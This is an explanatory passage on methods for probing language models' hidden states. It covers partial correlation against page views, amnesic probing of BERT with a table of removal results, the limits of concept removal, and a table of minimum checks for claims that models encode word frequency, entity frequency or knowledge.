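r = (r_pc − r_pv r_cv) / √((1 − r_pv²)(1 − r_cv²))

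If r_pc = 0.6, r_pv = 0.6 and r_cv = 0.8, this gives (0.6 − 0.48) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.25.

The correlation that remains between a probe's output and the mention counts after controlling for page views is hard to interpret. Fame causes both page views and mentions in the training text, so controlling for page views also removes much of the variation in mentions, and the remaining correlation can be small even if the model encodes entity frequency. A large remaining correlation may not reflect frequency either, because page views measure fame imperfectly and a probe that detects general fame would keep some correlation with the counts. The best evidence would come from entities with many mentions but few page views, or the reverse, such as a village that appears in thousands of automatically generated tables but that few people look up.

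If the claim is about knowledge, the test has to control for frequency. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict wrong answers after controlling for page views and entity type (p = 0.013 for Bielik 11B and below 0.001 for Qwen3 14B). But Qwen3 answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 real entities, so the Qwen3 result depends on very few cases. The paper also reports that, for Bielik, a gate based on the probe beats one based on page views, with scores of 0.662 and 0.606. These scores measure error, so lower is better, and either the two figures are in the wrong order or page views did better.

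### Readable but unused

None of these checks shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Removal tests address this by deleting the information and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the part of every hidden state that the probe relies on. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

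h_new = h − (w·h) w

For h = (4, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 4, and subtracting 4w from h gives (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of this new vector with w is zero, so this probe can no longer extract anything. Another probe may still succeed along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

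| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
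| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing any 738 destroys almost all the information in them.

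In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did, so BERT may use this information a little. They removed it just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may also use it in earlier layers. Belinkov also describes a study in which changing hidden states along a probe's gradient improved a model's subject-verb agreement on examples designed to test it, so models do use some of the features that probes find.

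*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) disputes that probes can isolate a concept well enough to remove it. This is a serious problem for entity frequency, because a probe's direction would probably mix frequency with knowledge and entity type, as the familiarity directions may do, and removing it would affect all three. Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also deleted other information. A study of entity frequency could run the same check by giving the model the true count.

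If removing the chosen component changes nothing, the model may still have the information in a nonlinear form or at another token. For example, a film's frequency could be readable both at the last token of its title and at the end of the question, so deleting it from one position may have no effect. Swapping values between real prompts, as Che and Li did with the familiarity latents, complements removal because it keeps the component within its normal range.

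### Minimum checks for each claim

| Claim | What the probe should predict | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden states encode word frequency | Token counts from the model's own training text, or from a close substitute | Test on tokens not used in training. Compare with random vectors or an untrained model, and with word length and spelling. |
| The hidden states encode entity frequency | Entity counts from the training text, including aliases and excluding namesakes | Test on new entities, and within each type, template and language. Compare with the spelling of the name, the frequency of its tokens, an untrained model and an outside text encoder. Include entities whose counts and page views disagree. |
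| The hidden states encode how much the model knows | Share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, or whether it will answer a particular question correctly | Test on new entities and relations. Compare with a regression on real counts and entity type, with another model's hidden states and with the model's own output scores. |
| The model uses the signal | Any of the above, with the checks for that claim | Remove the signal and measure the change in answers or refusals. Compare with removing equally many random directions and with removing related properties such as entity type. Swap values between real prompts to confirm the effect at normal strength. |
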